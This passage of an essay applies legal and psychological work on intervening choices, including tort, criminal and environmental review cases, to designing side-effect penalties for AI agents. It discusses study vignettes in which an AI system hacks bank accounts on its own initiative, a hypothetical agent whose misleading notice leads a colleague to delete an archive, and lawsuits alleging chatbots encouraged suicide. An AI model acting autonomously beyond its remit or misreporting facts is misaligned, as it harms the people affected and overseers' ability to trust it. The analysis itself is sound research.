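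This justifies Gewirth's condition about knowledge better than his own argument does. But it has a limit, because the colleague's decision is evidence of what the material is worth to her, and she may not know or care how much other staff need it.

### How people judge manipulated intermediaries

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments on how ordinary people assign responsibility when one person acts through another. The experiments used six stories, each a chain of five events that ends in a death. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill somebody, and he knocks over the man opposite, who dies. In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman attacks because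 he would rather kill somebody than be scalded.

In the first experiment, 480 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each party caused the death, acted freely and deserved blame. People held the businessman less responsible when the tourist had manipulated him. The later experiments varied one feature at a time, such as whether the first person foresaw the death or intended it. The largest reduction came from "bypassing", in which the manipulator gets around the other person's reasoning, for example by implanting a desire.

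The manipulator's intention also affects blame. Murray and Lombrozo describe an experiment from Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* about workers who attack a village under their government's influence. Participants blamed the workers less if the government influenced them intentionally than if it did so unintentionally.

A misleading notice does not bypass the colleague's reasoning in this sense. She still deliberates and acts on her beliefs, but one of them is false. These experiments therefore suggest that people would excuse her less than the drugged businessman, but they do not show by how much. Murray and Lombrozo mention a relevant 2012 study by Chandra Sripada, which suggested that manipulation reduces responsibility partly by distorting the information a person has.

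### How people judge chains of humans and AI systems

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a fictional bank robbery. In Study 1, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the system from 0 to 100, and estimated how likely the hacking would have been without each one.

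| Average rating in Study 1 | AI system | User |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the outcome | 80.4 | 42.2 |
| Deserves blame | 78.4 | 45.0 |
| Could foresee the outcome | 67.9 | 38.1 |
| Likelihood of the outcome without this party | 16.1 | 38.3 |

Study 2 varied how much the AI system decided, with just over 50 people in each of three groups. When the user told the system to hack the bank, people rated the user as more of a cause than the system, at 82.0 against 62.2. When the user asked only for money, as in Study 1, they rated the system higher, at 79.5 against 50.9 for the user. In the third version, the user asked for nothing and only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign. The system set itself the goal of gaining influence and hacked the bank to pursue it. The ratings were close to those in the second version, at 78.1 for the system and 48.0 for the user.

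Study 3 is closest to the archive because it puts the AI system first in the chain and a person second. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in the first two versions from Study 2, with about 80 people in each group. In one version, the AI system tells a human to make money by hacking the bank, and the human does it. In the other, it tells the human only to make money, and the human freely chooses to hack the bank. The table compares these with the original versions.

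| Instruction | Who gives it, and who hacks | Cause: instructor | Cause: hacker | Blame: instructor | Blame: hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank for money | Human, then AI | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Hack the bank for money | AI, then human | 56.3 | 84.4 | 57.3 | 87.1 |
| Make money | Human, then AI | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Make money | AI, then human | 27.4 | 92.7 | 25.9 | 93.9 |

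Carro and Lagnado's text gives slightly different averages for the swapped versions, but the pattern is the same. People blamed the human more than the AI system when the instruction was to hack the bank, whichever role the human had. When the instruction was only to make money, they put more blame on whoever chose the crime. An AI system that sets a harmless goal therefore gets little of the blame if a human freely picks illegal means, which is roughly what Gewirth's principle implies. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous than humans.

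A designer should not use these ratings to set a penalty. People rated an AI system's causal role at 27.4 and a human's at 50.9 for the same instruction, so a penalty based on such ratings would be about half as large for the AI system.

The ratings also do not measure how much difference each party made. In the last version, people rated the likelihood of the hacking without the AI system's instruction at about 46 out of 100. Since the hacking happened, this implies that the instruction raised its likelihood by about 54 points, twice the system's rating as a cause. A penalty for guidance needs an estimate of that difference, but readers' guesses about an invented robbery are a poor way to get one.

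Irrelevant details can also change the ratings. In a later study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. When the user asked only for money, the user's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done the same thing. An operator could therefore change such a score by describing its software differently.

The findings help predict how colleagues, journalists or jurors will react after an incident. They suggest that people will mostly blame a human who knowingly did the harm, even if an AI system started the chain of events. They are much less useful for predicting reactions to the misleading notice, because the human in Study 3 knows that hacking a bank is a crime, while the colleague does not know that she is destroying the only complete copy.

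## How tort and criminal law treat a third person's intervening choice

Courts need firmer rules than these intuitions because they decide who pays compensation and who goes to prison. Tort law lets people sue someone who harmed them, for example through carelessness, while criminal law lets the state punish offenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law describes a two-stage inquiry. A court first applies the but-for test, checking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If it would not have, the court then asks whether that conduct was also a proximate cause, close enough to the harm to carry liability.

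Suppose the colleague deleted the old copy after reading the misleading notice, and the office sues the company that runs the agent. The office has to show only that the wrong was more likely than not a but-for cause of the injury (Robertson, 2009). The chance of deletion was 0.6 with the notice and 0.1 without it. If everybody who would have deleted the copy without the notice would also delete it after reading the notice, the notice made the difference in 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, of deletions, so the office easily passes the but-for test.

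Proximate cause is harder to decide, because the colleague chose to delete the copy. A superseding cause, or *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act), is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Lawyers disagree about which choices qualify.

### Free, deliberate and informed acts

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré imagine a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and a forest burns down, he caused the fire. If the flames are dying and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused it. Hart and Honoré conclude that a chain of causes ordinarily ends at another person's free, deliberate and informed act, if that person means to exploit the situation and bring about the harm.

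On this rule, the causal chain ends if the colleague deletes the archive after the honest notice, knowing what the office will lose. It continues if she deletes it after the misleading notice, because she doesn't know about the loss. Hart and Honoré made a separate category for people who give others a reason to act, by persuading, threatening or deceiving them. Someone who does this on purpose can be responsible for the result even if the other person acts freely. So an agent that posts the honest notice to get the archive deleted could still be responsible.

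English criminal law applies the rule strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a man told Kennedy that he wanted "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it over. The man injected himself and died.

A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the conviction in 2007. The Lords had to decide when a court may convict a supplier of manslaughter if the user freely injects the drug and dies, a question quoted in a later judgment published by The National Archives. They answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never."

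Kennedy's warning shows that he had foreseen the danger, so foreseeability alone was not enough to make him liable for the death. The Lords reasoned that the criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves. They recognised exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and for people acting under duress, deception or mistake. The man who died had made the choice himself, whereas when the colleague deletes the archive, much of the loss falls on other staff who had no part in that choice.

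### Deception, pressure and incapacity

Two of these exceptions appear together in the English case *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder. The nurse didn't know what the bottle contained, and the boy was too young to understand what he was doing, so neither broke the chain of causation.

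Pressure has a similar effect. In *R v Roberts* (1971), a woman jumped from a moving car to escape the driver's sexual advances and hurt herself. She decided to jump, but only because he had left her with bad alternatives. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for assault causing her injuries, because her reaction was a foreseeable result of what he had done.

The colleague resembles the nurse, except that she could have looked inside the new copy. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a decision-maker who had a chance to check. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist. Two supervisors resented his time on military duty. One gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. The other later reported that he had disobeyed the warning, which Staub also denied. Linda Buck, the head of human resources,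 bore him no hostility, but she relied on the report, reviewed his file and fired him. When he complained that the original warning was fabricated, she didn't ask the supervisor who had issued it.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had looked beyond what the supervisors told her, and so had not relied on them blindly. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that an injury can have several proximate causes and that Buck's judgement and the supervisors' bias were both proximate causes of the dismissal. Her judgement could not be a superseding cause, because the Court reserves that term for unforeseeable causes of independent origin.

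The Court also rejected the hospital's argument that an independent investigation should always clear an employer. An investigation clears the employer only if it leads to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. By the same reasoning, a quick look at the archive would not break the chain of causation if the colleague still relied on the notice. But if she found that a court had ordered the office to erase the old copy, and deleted it for that reason, the notice would no longer matter.

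The Court argued that if the final decision-maker's judgement always broke the chain of causation, an employer could give the power to dismiss people to an isolated official, have that official read files written by biased supervisors, and escape liability for the bias. An agent that isn't held responsible for how its colleagues react could similarly escape responsibility for harm it causes through them.

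*Staub* is narrower than the archive case in that Staub had to show that the supervisors intended his dismissal, because the law he relied on required discrimination to motivate the employer's action. The Court said that merely foreseeing the dismissal would not have been enough to make the supervisors responsible. An agent that misleads a colleague by mistake has no such intention, but claims for negligence (harmful carelessness) do not require one.

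### Acts the defendant should have guarded against

A person can also be liable for a wrong that someone else commits freely and with full knowledge. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for about two hours to fetch wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief knew what he was doing, but the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. The theft did not excuse the decorator, because he had a duty to secure the door in case somebody came in to steal.

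Krakovna's agent that leaves a house open to strangers is in much the same position as the decorator in *Stansbie*. The case also counts against Turner's rule for exempting people's reactions, which doesn't penalize an agent when a person deletes files, even if the agent unlocked the folder. If the agent's job includes keeping the folder locked, *Stansbie* suggests that the agent should be held responsible for what people do once the folder is open.

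The House of Lords extended this reasoning to prisoners in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). Three officers had taken a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour for a training exercise and went to bed when they were supposed to be keeping them under control. Seven of the offenders escaped, took a yacht and collided with another, which they then boarded and damaged further. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers.

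The Lords had to decide whether the officers could owe the owners any duty, so they assumed the owners could prove their account of the facts. The Home Office argued that nobody is liable for a wrong done by an adult who is not their employee or representative. Lord Reid replied that the claim concerned the officers' own carelessness, not responsibility for what the offenders did. The officers knew or should have known that the offenders would probably try to escape by boat and damage something. The majority ruled for the owners.

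Lord Reid also proposed a test for intervening acts in general. The act must have been "very likely to happen", whether it was innocent, careless or criminal. A foreseeable possibility is not enough. Somebody who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but the prize is not a probable result of the purchase. He supported the test with a Scottish case in which a showman advertised a balloon landing and the crowd trampled a farmer's crops. The court allowed the farmer's claim to proceed because the showman should have expected people to rush to wherever the balloon came down.

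*Lamb v Camden LBC* (Court of Appeal, 1981) shows how much depends on the word "likely". A council's contractors damaged a water main, which made Mrs Lamb's house unfit to live in, and squatters moved in. Repairing the damage they did and replacing what they stole cost nearly £30,000. The first judge used Lord Reid's test and found this loss too remote from the council's mistake. The Court of Appeal also ruled against her, but its judges gave different reasons. Lord Denning preferred to decide the case on policy, reasoning that householders can keep squatters out and insure against them.

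### The Restatement's risk standard

American courts often consult the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. According to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, a superseding cause relieved a negligent defendant of liability under the second edition. A third person's crime or careless act did not relieve the defendant if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence, or if the likelihood of such an act was what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

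The third edition drops the term. Under section 29, defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies the same standard when a natural event or another person's independent act also contributed to the harm. Under section 19, conduct can also be careless because it foreseeably permits or combines with somebody else's misconduct. For example, the decorator was careless to leave the door unlocked because of the risk of theft, and theft was the harm that resulted.

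*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) illustrates the change with a railway crossing. A train engineer fails to sound the horn, and a careless driver pushes another car onto the track, where the train hits it. Under the older approach, the engineer could escape liability because the careless driver acted later. Under the Restatement, the engineer can be liable too, and a jury divides the damages by each person's share of the fault.

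In another pair of examples, a manufacturing defect makes a car stall on a railroad track. In one, a train engineer deliberately runs it over despite having plenty of time to stop. In the other, a sinkhole opens and swallows it. The Restatement relieves the manufacturer of liability in both cases because neither event was among the risks that made selling the car careless. Goldberg and Zipursky object that this makes the engineer's malice matter only because it is unusual. Turner's rule, which treats people differently from conveyor belts, rests on the opposite of the Restatement's view.

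Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that the Restatement misdescribes the law. Its rules could make someone liable for co-signing a car loan for a friend prone to road rage, or for making fertilizer that terrorists turn into a bomb, and courts have rejected similar claims. They think the drafters adopted the rules partly to stop judges from taking these questions away from juries. But some courts use similar rules. In a case about an injured rescuer, the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) describes a lower court's view that even an intentional crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm fell within the foreseeable risk.

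The tests give different results for the archive. The table assumes that posting the honest notice is not careless. In the last row, a colleague knows that the new copy is incomplete and deletes the old copy out of spite, using the misleading notice as cover.

| What happens | Hart and Honoré | Lord Reid | Restatement (Third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading notice, mistaken deletion | Chain continues | Continues if 0.6 is likely enough | Within the risk that made the notice careless |
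| Honest notice, informed deletion | Chain ends | Continues if 0.6 is likely enough | No liability, because the notice was not careless |
| Misleading notice, spiteful deletion | Chain ends | Ends unless spite was likely | Outside the risk unless spite was a reason for care |

Lord Reid's test concerns only causation. The office would still have to prove carelessness, so its claim over the honest notice would also fail under that test.

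### Moore's objection and the reply from autonomy

The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects the idea that free choices break causal chains. In *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), he argues that a choice has causes like any other event, so nothing about causation itself explains why a choice should end one chain and begin another. In his view, a man who throws away a lit cigarette and starts a forest fire helps to cause the forest's destruction, whether a breeze or another man with petrol keeps the fire going. Courts that want to excuse the first man therefore need a moral reason.

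Defenders can reply that Hart and Honoré were describing what people mean by "cause" when they decide who should answer for a harm. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology and finds strong empirical support for their principles about choices and abnormal events. Carro and Lagnado's participants also put most of the blame on whoever freely chose the crime, which fits this account. But a common way of judging can still be mistaken, so this evidence does not answer Moore.

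A better reply is that ending liability at an informed choice protects autonomy, though this is a moral reason. If people were liable for everything that informed adults did with their help, they would have good reason to restrict one another's choices. A shopkeeper, for example, might refuse to sell alcohol to anybody who looked sad. Ending liability at an informed choice prevents this human equivalent of clinginess.

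Moore's argument still matters for measuring the size of an effect. Autonomy is a reason not to count the 5 units that the honest notice adds against the agent, but those units are still part of the effect.

### Suits over chatbots

Since 2024, families have sued AI companies over suicides and killings that followed long conversations with chatbots. In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after the death of her son Sewell Setzer, who had started using the Character.AI app at 14. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents her, argues that his suicide was the predictable result of months of manipulation by the app's characters.

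In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. At that stage a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may offer false hope. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several similar suits, so no jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

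The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company answered that his misuse of the product had "directly and proximately" caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back to the age of 11, which bears on but-for causation because it suggests he might have died even without ChatGPT. If a court applied the standard from *Kennedy*, Raine's age would count against OpenAI's argument about proximate cause.

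In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the eight described in the motion. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026). For the three adults, much may depend on how far the chatbot distorted their beliefs.

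The case closest to the misleading notice concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. As IBTimes UK reports in *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), her parents allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and dismissed the symptoms that followed. The allegations remain unproven. If they are true, she made her own decision but relied on false reassurance, and Hart and Honoré would not call that an informed choice.

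Other suits concern people whom a user harmed. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in a California court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or halt the federal suit because of the state one. The judge refused in April 2026 (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, 2026), noting that the chatbot's design did not necessarily cause both deaths or neither. The ruling distinguishes a user's harm to himself from his harm to somebody else, but does not decide whether the design caused either death. The same distinction separates *Kennedy* from *Dorset Yacht*.

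Foreseeability is central to the suits in which victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anybody (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In late November 2026, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of several of these claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

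Causation may remain the hardest thing to prove. John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology quoted in *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* (Homeland Security News Wire), said that it is not easy to prove how a particular technology harmed a particular person. But juries sometimes accept that a design caused harm through users' own choices. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*, 2026).

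### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union has settled part of the question by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December that year to put it into national law.

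Under Article 13, a company's liability stays the same even if a third party's act or omission also caused the damage. A court may reduce or remove the liability if the injured person was at fault. Suppose an AI assistant wrongly tells a family that all their photographs are on a new drive, and a cousin wipes the old one. If the assistant was defective and the defect helped cause the loss, the manufacturer owes the full amount even though the cousin wiped the drive. If the owner of the photographs wiped it without looking, the manufacturer may owe less.

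Article 13 applies only if the defect was also a cause of the damage, so a manufacturer could still use the older arguments to claim that the cousin's choice was the only legal cause. Article 10 gives the injured person some help by requiring courts to presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

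The directive would not help the office with its archive. It compensates only natural persons, and it excludes data used for professional purposes.

California has legislated on a different intervening actor, the AI system itself. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (California Legislature), enacted by AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore could not defend itself by arguing that its agent posted the notice on its own initiative, as a decorator might blame a thief.

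The same section preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. The company that runs the archive agent could still argue that the colleague should have checked the new copy. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), the bill's author, Maggy Krell, cited cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm or suicide. But in its defence against the Raines, OpenAI blamed the user rather than an autonomous machine, so AB 316 does not exclude that defence.

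### From liability to a penalty

These cases suggest that before exempting a person's choice, a designer should check whether the person knew what the office would lose, whether anybody had threatened her, whether she was able to understand the decision, and whether it was the agent's job to prevent what she did. Under *Staub*, the designer would also check whether her reasons had anything to do with what the agent told her. The designer can learn much of this from messages, permissions and logs, without settling whether the person's will was free in some deeper sense.

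Court awards are a poor guide to the size of a penalty. A court considers one past loss, and the usual but-for test is all-or-nothing. The office would recover 10 units after every deletion that followed the misleading notice, even though some colleagues would have deleted the copy anyway. That averages 0.6 × 10 = 6 units per notice, although the notice adds only 5.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a vaguer notice raises the chance of deletion from 0.1 to 0.18. The added vagueness accounts for only 0.08/0.18, or about 44%, of deletions, so the office recovers nothing. An agent could post thousands of these notices, each adding 0.8 units of expected loss, and its operator would owe no compensation. A penalty based on expected loss would be 0.8 units per notice.

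Negligence also requires a breach of duty. If the agent had trusted a false report from a normally reliable backup program, a court might find that the agent's operator had taken reasonable care and owed nothing. The penalty would still be 5 units. A designer could add a test of reasonable care, but someone would have to specify what care each task requires, and these penalties are meant to avoid the need for such specifications.

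The law of duties does suggest a way to fix one fault of the stepwise baseline. People generally have no legal duty to rescue strangers, just as an inaction baseline does not penalize an agent for losses it fails to prevent. But under section 39 of the Restatement (Third), people whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce that risk, even if the conduct was blameless. A similar rule for the archive would require the agent to post a correction once it learned of its mistake, which the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to do.

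Courts can hold several parties liable for the same harm, and Article 12 of the EU directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. The person can collect that amount only once, because the money compensates for a fixed loss. A side-effect penalty compensates nobody, so the penalties don't have to add up to the loss. The agent's penalty can stay at 5 units whether the office disciplines the colleague or forgives her.

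## How environmental reviews count the choices of third parties

Environmental review resembles setting a side-effect penalty more closely than awarding damages does, because officials predict a project's effects before they approve it. Many of those effects arise later, when other people drill, build or drive. A designer also has to set the penalty before anybody knows what the colleague will do, whereas a court awards damages for a loss that has already happened.

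In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to report on the significant effects of major projects and on feasible alternatives. Reviewers compare the project with an inaction baseline called the no-action alternative, which describes what will happen if the project does not go ahead. The law requires only the report, so an agency may still approve a harmful project once it has described the harm.

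Environmental reviews cover both direct and indirect effects. US regulations long defined direct effects as those that occur at the same time and place as the action, and indirect effects as those that occur later or farther away but are still reasonably foreseeable. The colleague's deletion, three steps after the notice, would be an indirect effect.

### Mexican trucks and an impossible baseline

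*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) concerned a ban on new permits for Mexican trucking companies. In 2001 the President said he would lift the ban once the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had prepared new rules for these companies. Congress then barred the agency from processing their permit applications until it had issued safety and application rules. No new Mexican company could therefore operate in the interior of the United States until the agency acted, and opponents argued that the trucks' exhaust was an effect of the rules.

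The agency had compared three scenarios. In the first, the President kept the ban. In the second, he lifted it but the agency issued no rules. In the third, he lifted it and the agency issued them. The second scenario was legally impossible, because Congress had blocked all applications until the rules existed. But by comparing the third scenario with the second, the agency could treat the arrival of the trucks as something that would happen anyway. That left only the effects of extra roadside inspections, such as a little more exhaust and noise, which the agency found insignificant. If it had compared the third scenario with the first, all the additional trucks would have counted.

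The Supreme Court unanimously accepted the agency's approach. The law required the agency to register any company willing and able to meet the safety and financial requirements, so it could not turn trucks away because of their exhaust. The Court held that NEPA requires a "reasonably close causal relationship", which it likened to proximate cause in tort law, and that but-for causation was not enough. Under this standard, an agency with no power to prevent an effect is not a legally relevant cause of it. The Court attributed the trucks' entry to the President and Congress instead.

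This reasoning depends on what the agency could have done with the information, not on whether the truckers chose freely. A report on exhaust could not have changed a decision that was outside the agency's power.

The opponents also lost under the Clean Air Act, although its regulations use a but-for test of causation. The regulations count later emissions only if an agency can practicably control them and will keep doing so, and the agency in this case had no control over the trucks' exhaust.

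### A railway and the oil it would carry

The agency in the US Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) had more discretion. Seven Utah counties wanted to build 88 miles of railway from the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, produced a review of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The Board estimated that the extra oil could lead to greenhouse gas emissions of between 0.04% and 0.1% of the global total (Sweden emits about 0.1%). But it did not fully analyse the drilling or refining, because other companies would do both and other authorities regulated them.

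An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the Board should have examined these foreseeable effects more closely. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. Five justices held that a separate project breaks the chain of proximate causation, even if the agency can foresee it. They added that the Board had no authority over drilling or refining, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable decision about where to stop its review.

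The majority still allowed for some distant effects. An agency may have to consider the harm if a project pollutes a river and harms fish many miles away, but it need not consider the effects of houses that somebody builds nearby because of a new highway. Turner's rule for AI agents similarly separates people's reactions from physical processes.

No justice dissented, but Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed only with the result. They reasoned that the Board had no legal power to reject the railway over what companies would do with the oil, since railways must carry any goods on reasonable request. In Sotomayor's view, the more authority an agency has to prevent an effect, the greater its duty to consider it. An agency that may lawfully refuse a project because of other people's later activities would therefore usually have to review those activities. The majority would let the agency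 leave them out if they belonged to a separate project.

Earlier in the case, in 2021, Board member Oberman cast the only vote against the railway. He argued that the Board could refuse approval because of the oil development, especially since the railway's whole purpose was to stimulate it.

### A well and the fuel that other people burn

A year before *Seven County*, the UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). A developer wanted to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey over 20 years. British law, which implemented a European Union directive, required an assessment of the project's likely direct and indirect effects. The council first told the developer to include the warming that the oil would cause, but later accepted a report that covered only emissions from the site. Sarah Finch, who lived nearby, challenged the planning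 permission.

Including the fuel changed the figures dramatically. The site itself would emit 140,958 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which the developer called negligible. A council officer later estimated the emissions from burning the oil by multiplying the expected output by a standard conversion factor:

3.3 million tonnes of oil × 3.22 = 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide

That is about 75 times the figure in the developer's report.

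The court held by three votes to two that the burning of the oil was an effect of the project. The parties had agreed that somebody would inevitably refine and burn the oil. Essex Court Chambers' *The Downstream Effects of Finch* (2025) notes that this satisfied all three tests of causation that Lord Leggatt considered for the majority. The weakest was the but-for test, and the strongest required the extraction to be both necessary and sufficient for the burning.

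The remaining test came from a pollution case in which an unknown person opened the tap on a company's diesel tank and the oil ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution, because such an act breaks the chain of causation only if it is extraordinary. Refining and burning oil are very ordinary acts, so they would not break the chain under this test.

The developer argued that the emissions were outside its control because other companies would refine the oil. Lord Leggatt replied that the developer controlled them completely, since nobody could burn the oil if it stayed in the ground. He added that refining did not break the causal chain, because it did not change the oil's basic nature or intended use.

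The UK Supreme Court did not think that every manufacturer would have to answer for its customers' emissions. Steel can end up in many different products, and the emissions depend on countless later decisions about how people use them. Other people also make the later choices about oil, but the court distinguished it from steel by how far the initial decision to produce it determines the emissions that follow.

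Lord Sales dissented, joined by Lord Richards. He thought that "effects of the project" did not naturally include emissions from fuel burnt elsewhere. Central government deals with those emissions through national policy, and he considered it constitutionally inappropriate for a local council to act on its own views about them. Clinginess raises a similar concern, since an agent that locks the folder takes over its colleague's decision.

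### Why the courts reached different answers

Inevitability explains part of the difference. Extracting the oil at Horse Hill guaranteed that somebody would burn it, while the effects of the Utah railway depended on wells that nobody had yet planned and on refineries' willingness to take the oil. But inevitability cannot explain the whole difference, because the American majority would have excluded the drilling and refining even if they were foreseeable.

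Legal power explains more of the difference between the two decisions. Surrey County Council could consider the emissions when deciding whether to allow the wells, but the Board had no authority to reject a railway because of its cargo. On Sotomayor's reasoning, both results could therefore be right. The American majority's rule about separate projects is harder to reconcile with *Finch*, because a refinery is also a separate project.

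The courts also differ over who decides what counts. In Britain, all five judges rejected the idea that two councils could reasonably disagree about whether the burning was an effect of the wells. Lord Leggatt called such inconsistency "a form of arbitrary administration". He left councils some discretion over whether an effect is likely and whether anybody can assess it. The American majority gives agencies broad discretion over the scope of each review, partly because long reviews delay construction. In 2023 Congress limited these reviews to 150 pages and two years.

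Both courts needed more than the causal facts to settle the matter. Lord Leggatt said that a legal test of causation depends on why someone is asking. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part III* (2024) makes a similar point about American reviews, whose purposes differ from those of tort law. A side-effect penalty is meant to change what an agent does. Sotomayor's test is therefore the more useful model, because it identifies effects that the decision-maker could have acted to avoid.

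### Guidance and rulings since *Finch*

After *Finch*, the British government paused its reviews of offshore oil and gas projects in August 2024 and published new guidance in June 2025. *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (Tromans, David and Keating, 2025) explains that developers must now assess the effects of other people burning their fuel. They should start by assuming that people will burn all of it. A developer with good evidence that some will become plastic, for example, may present that scenario too, but must still show the figure for full combustion.

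The guidance also requires reviewers to assume that these emissions would be zero if the project did not go ahead. Oil companies often argue that another producer would supply the same customers, so leaving the oil in the ground would not reduce emissions. The guidance lets a developer use this argument only to put the figure in context, and the developer must then show that its oil would replace imports and that nobody else would want those imports. According to Tromans and colleagues, such arguments often lack credible evidence, as a case about a coal mine at Whitehaven showed.

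A baseline of zero is simple, but it ignores how other producers would respond. In *Finch*, the UK Supreme Court cited an estimate that each barrel left undeveloped reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels over the longer term. If the same range applied to Horse Hill, leaving the oil in the ground would reduce net emissions by about 2.1 to 6.4 million tonnes, rather than by nothing or by the full 10.6 million.

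Courts applying the same European directive have sometimes disagreed. Mayer (2025), in *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions*, contrasts *Finch* with an earlier Scottish ruling that a review of the Vorlich oil field did not have to include emissions from burning its oil.

The US Supreme Court decided *Seven County* while the government was already changing the rules for environmental reviews. Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* says the Trump administration was acting swiftly to overhaul the review process. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, describe substantial uncertainty about how federal reviews would work. They read the decision as no longer requiring agencies to analyse effects that are separate in time or place or outside the agencies' control.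 An agency may still choose to study more than the law requires, as the Board did when it estimated the emissions from the extra oil.

### Reviewing the same emissions more than once

A new oil refinery in Britain also needs an environmental assessment. In *Finch*, the developer's lawyer accepted that a refinery's assessment would have to include emissions from burning its products. If reviewers must also count those emissions in the oil well's assessment, the same 10.6 million tonnes appear in two reports. If the fuel goes to a power station that needs an assessment, they appear in a third, and adding the reports together gives 31.8 million tonnes.

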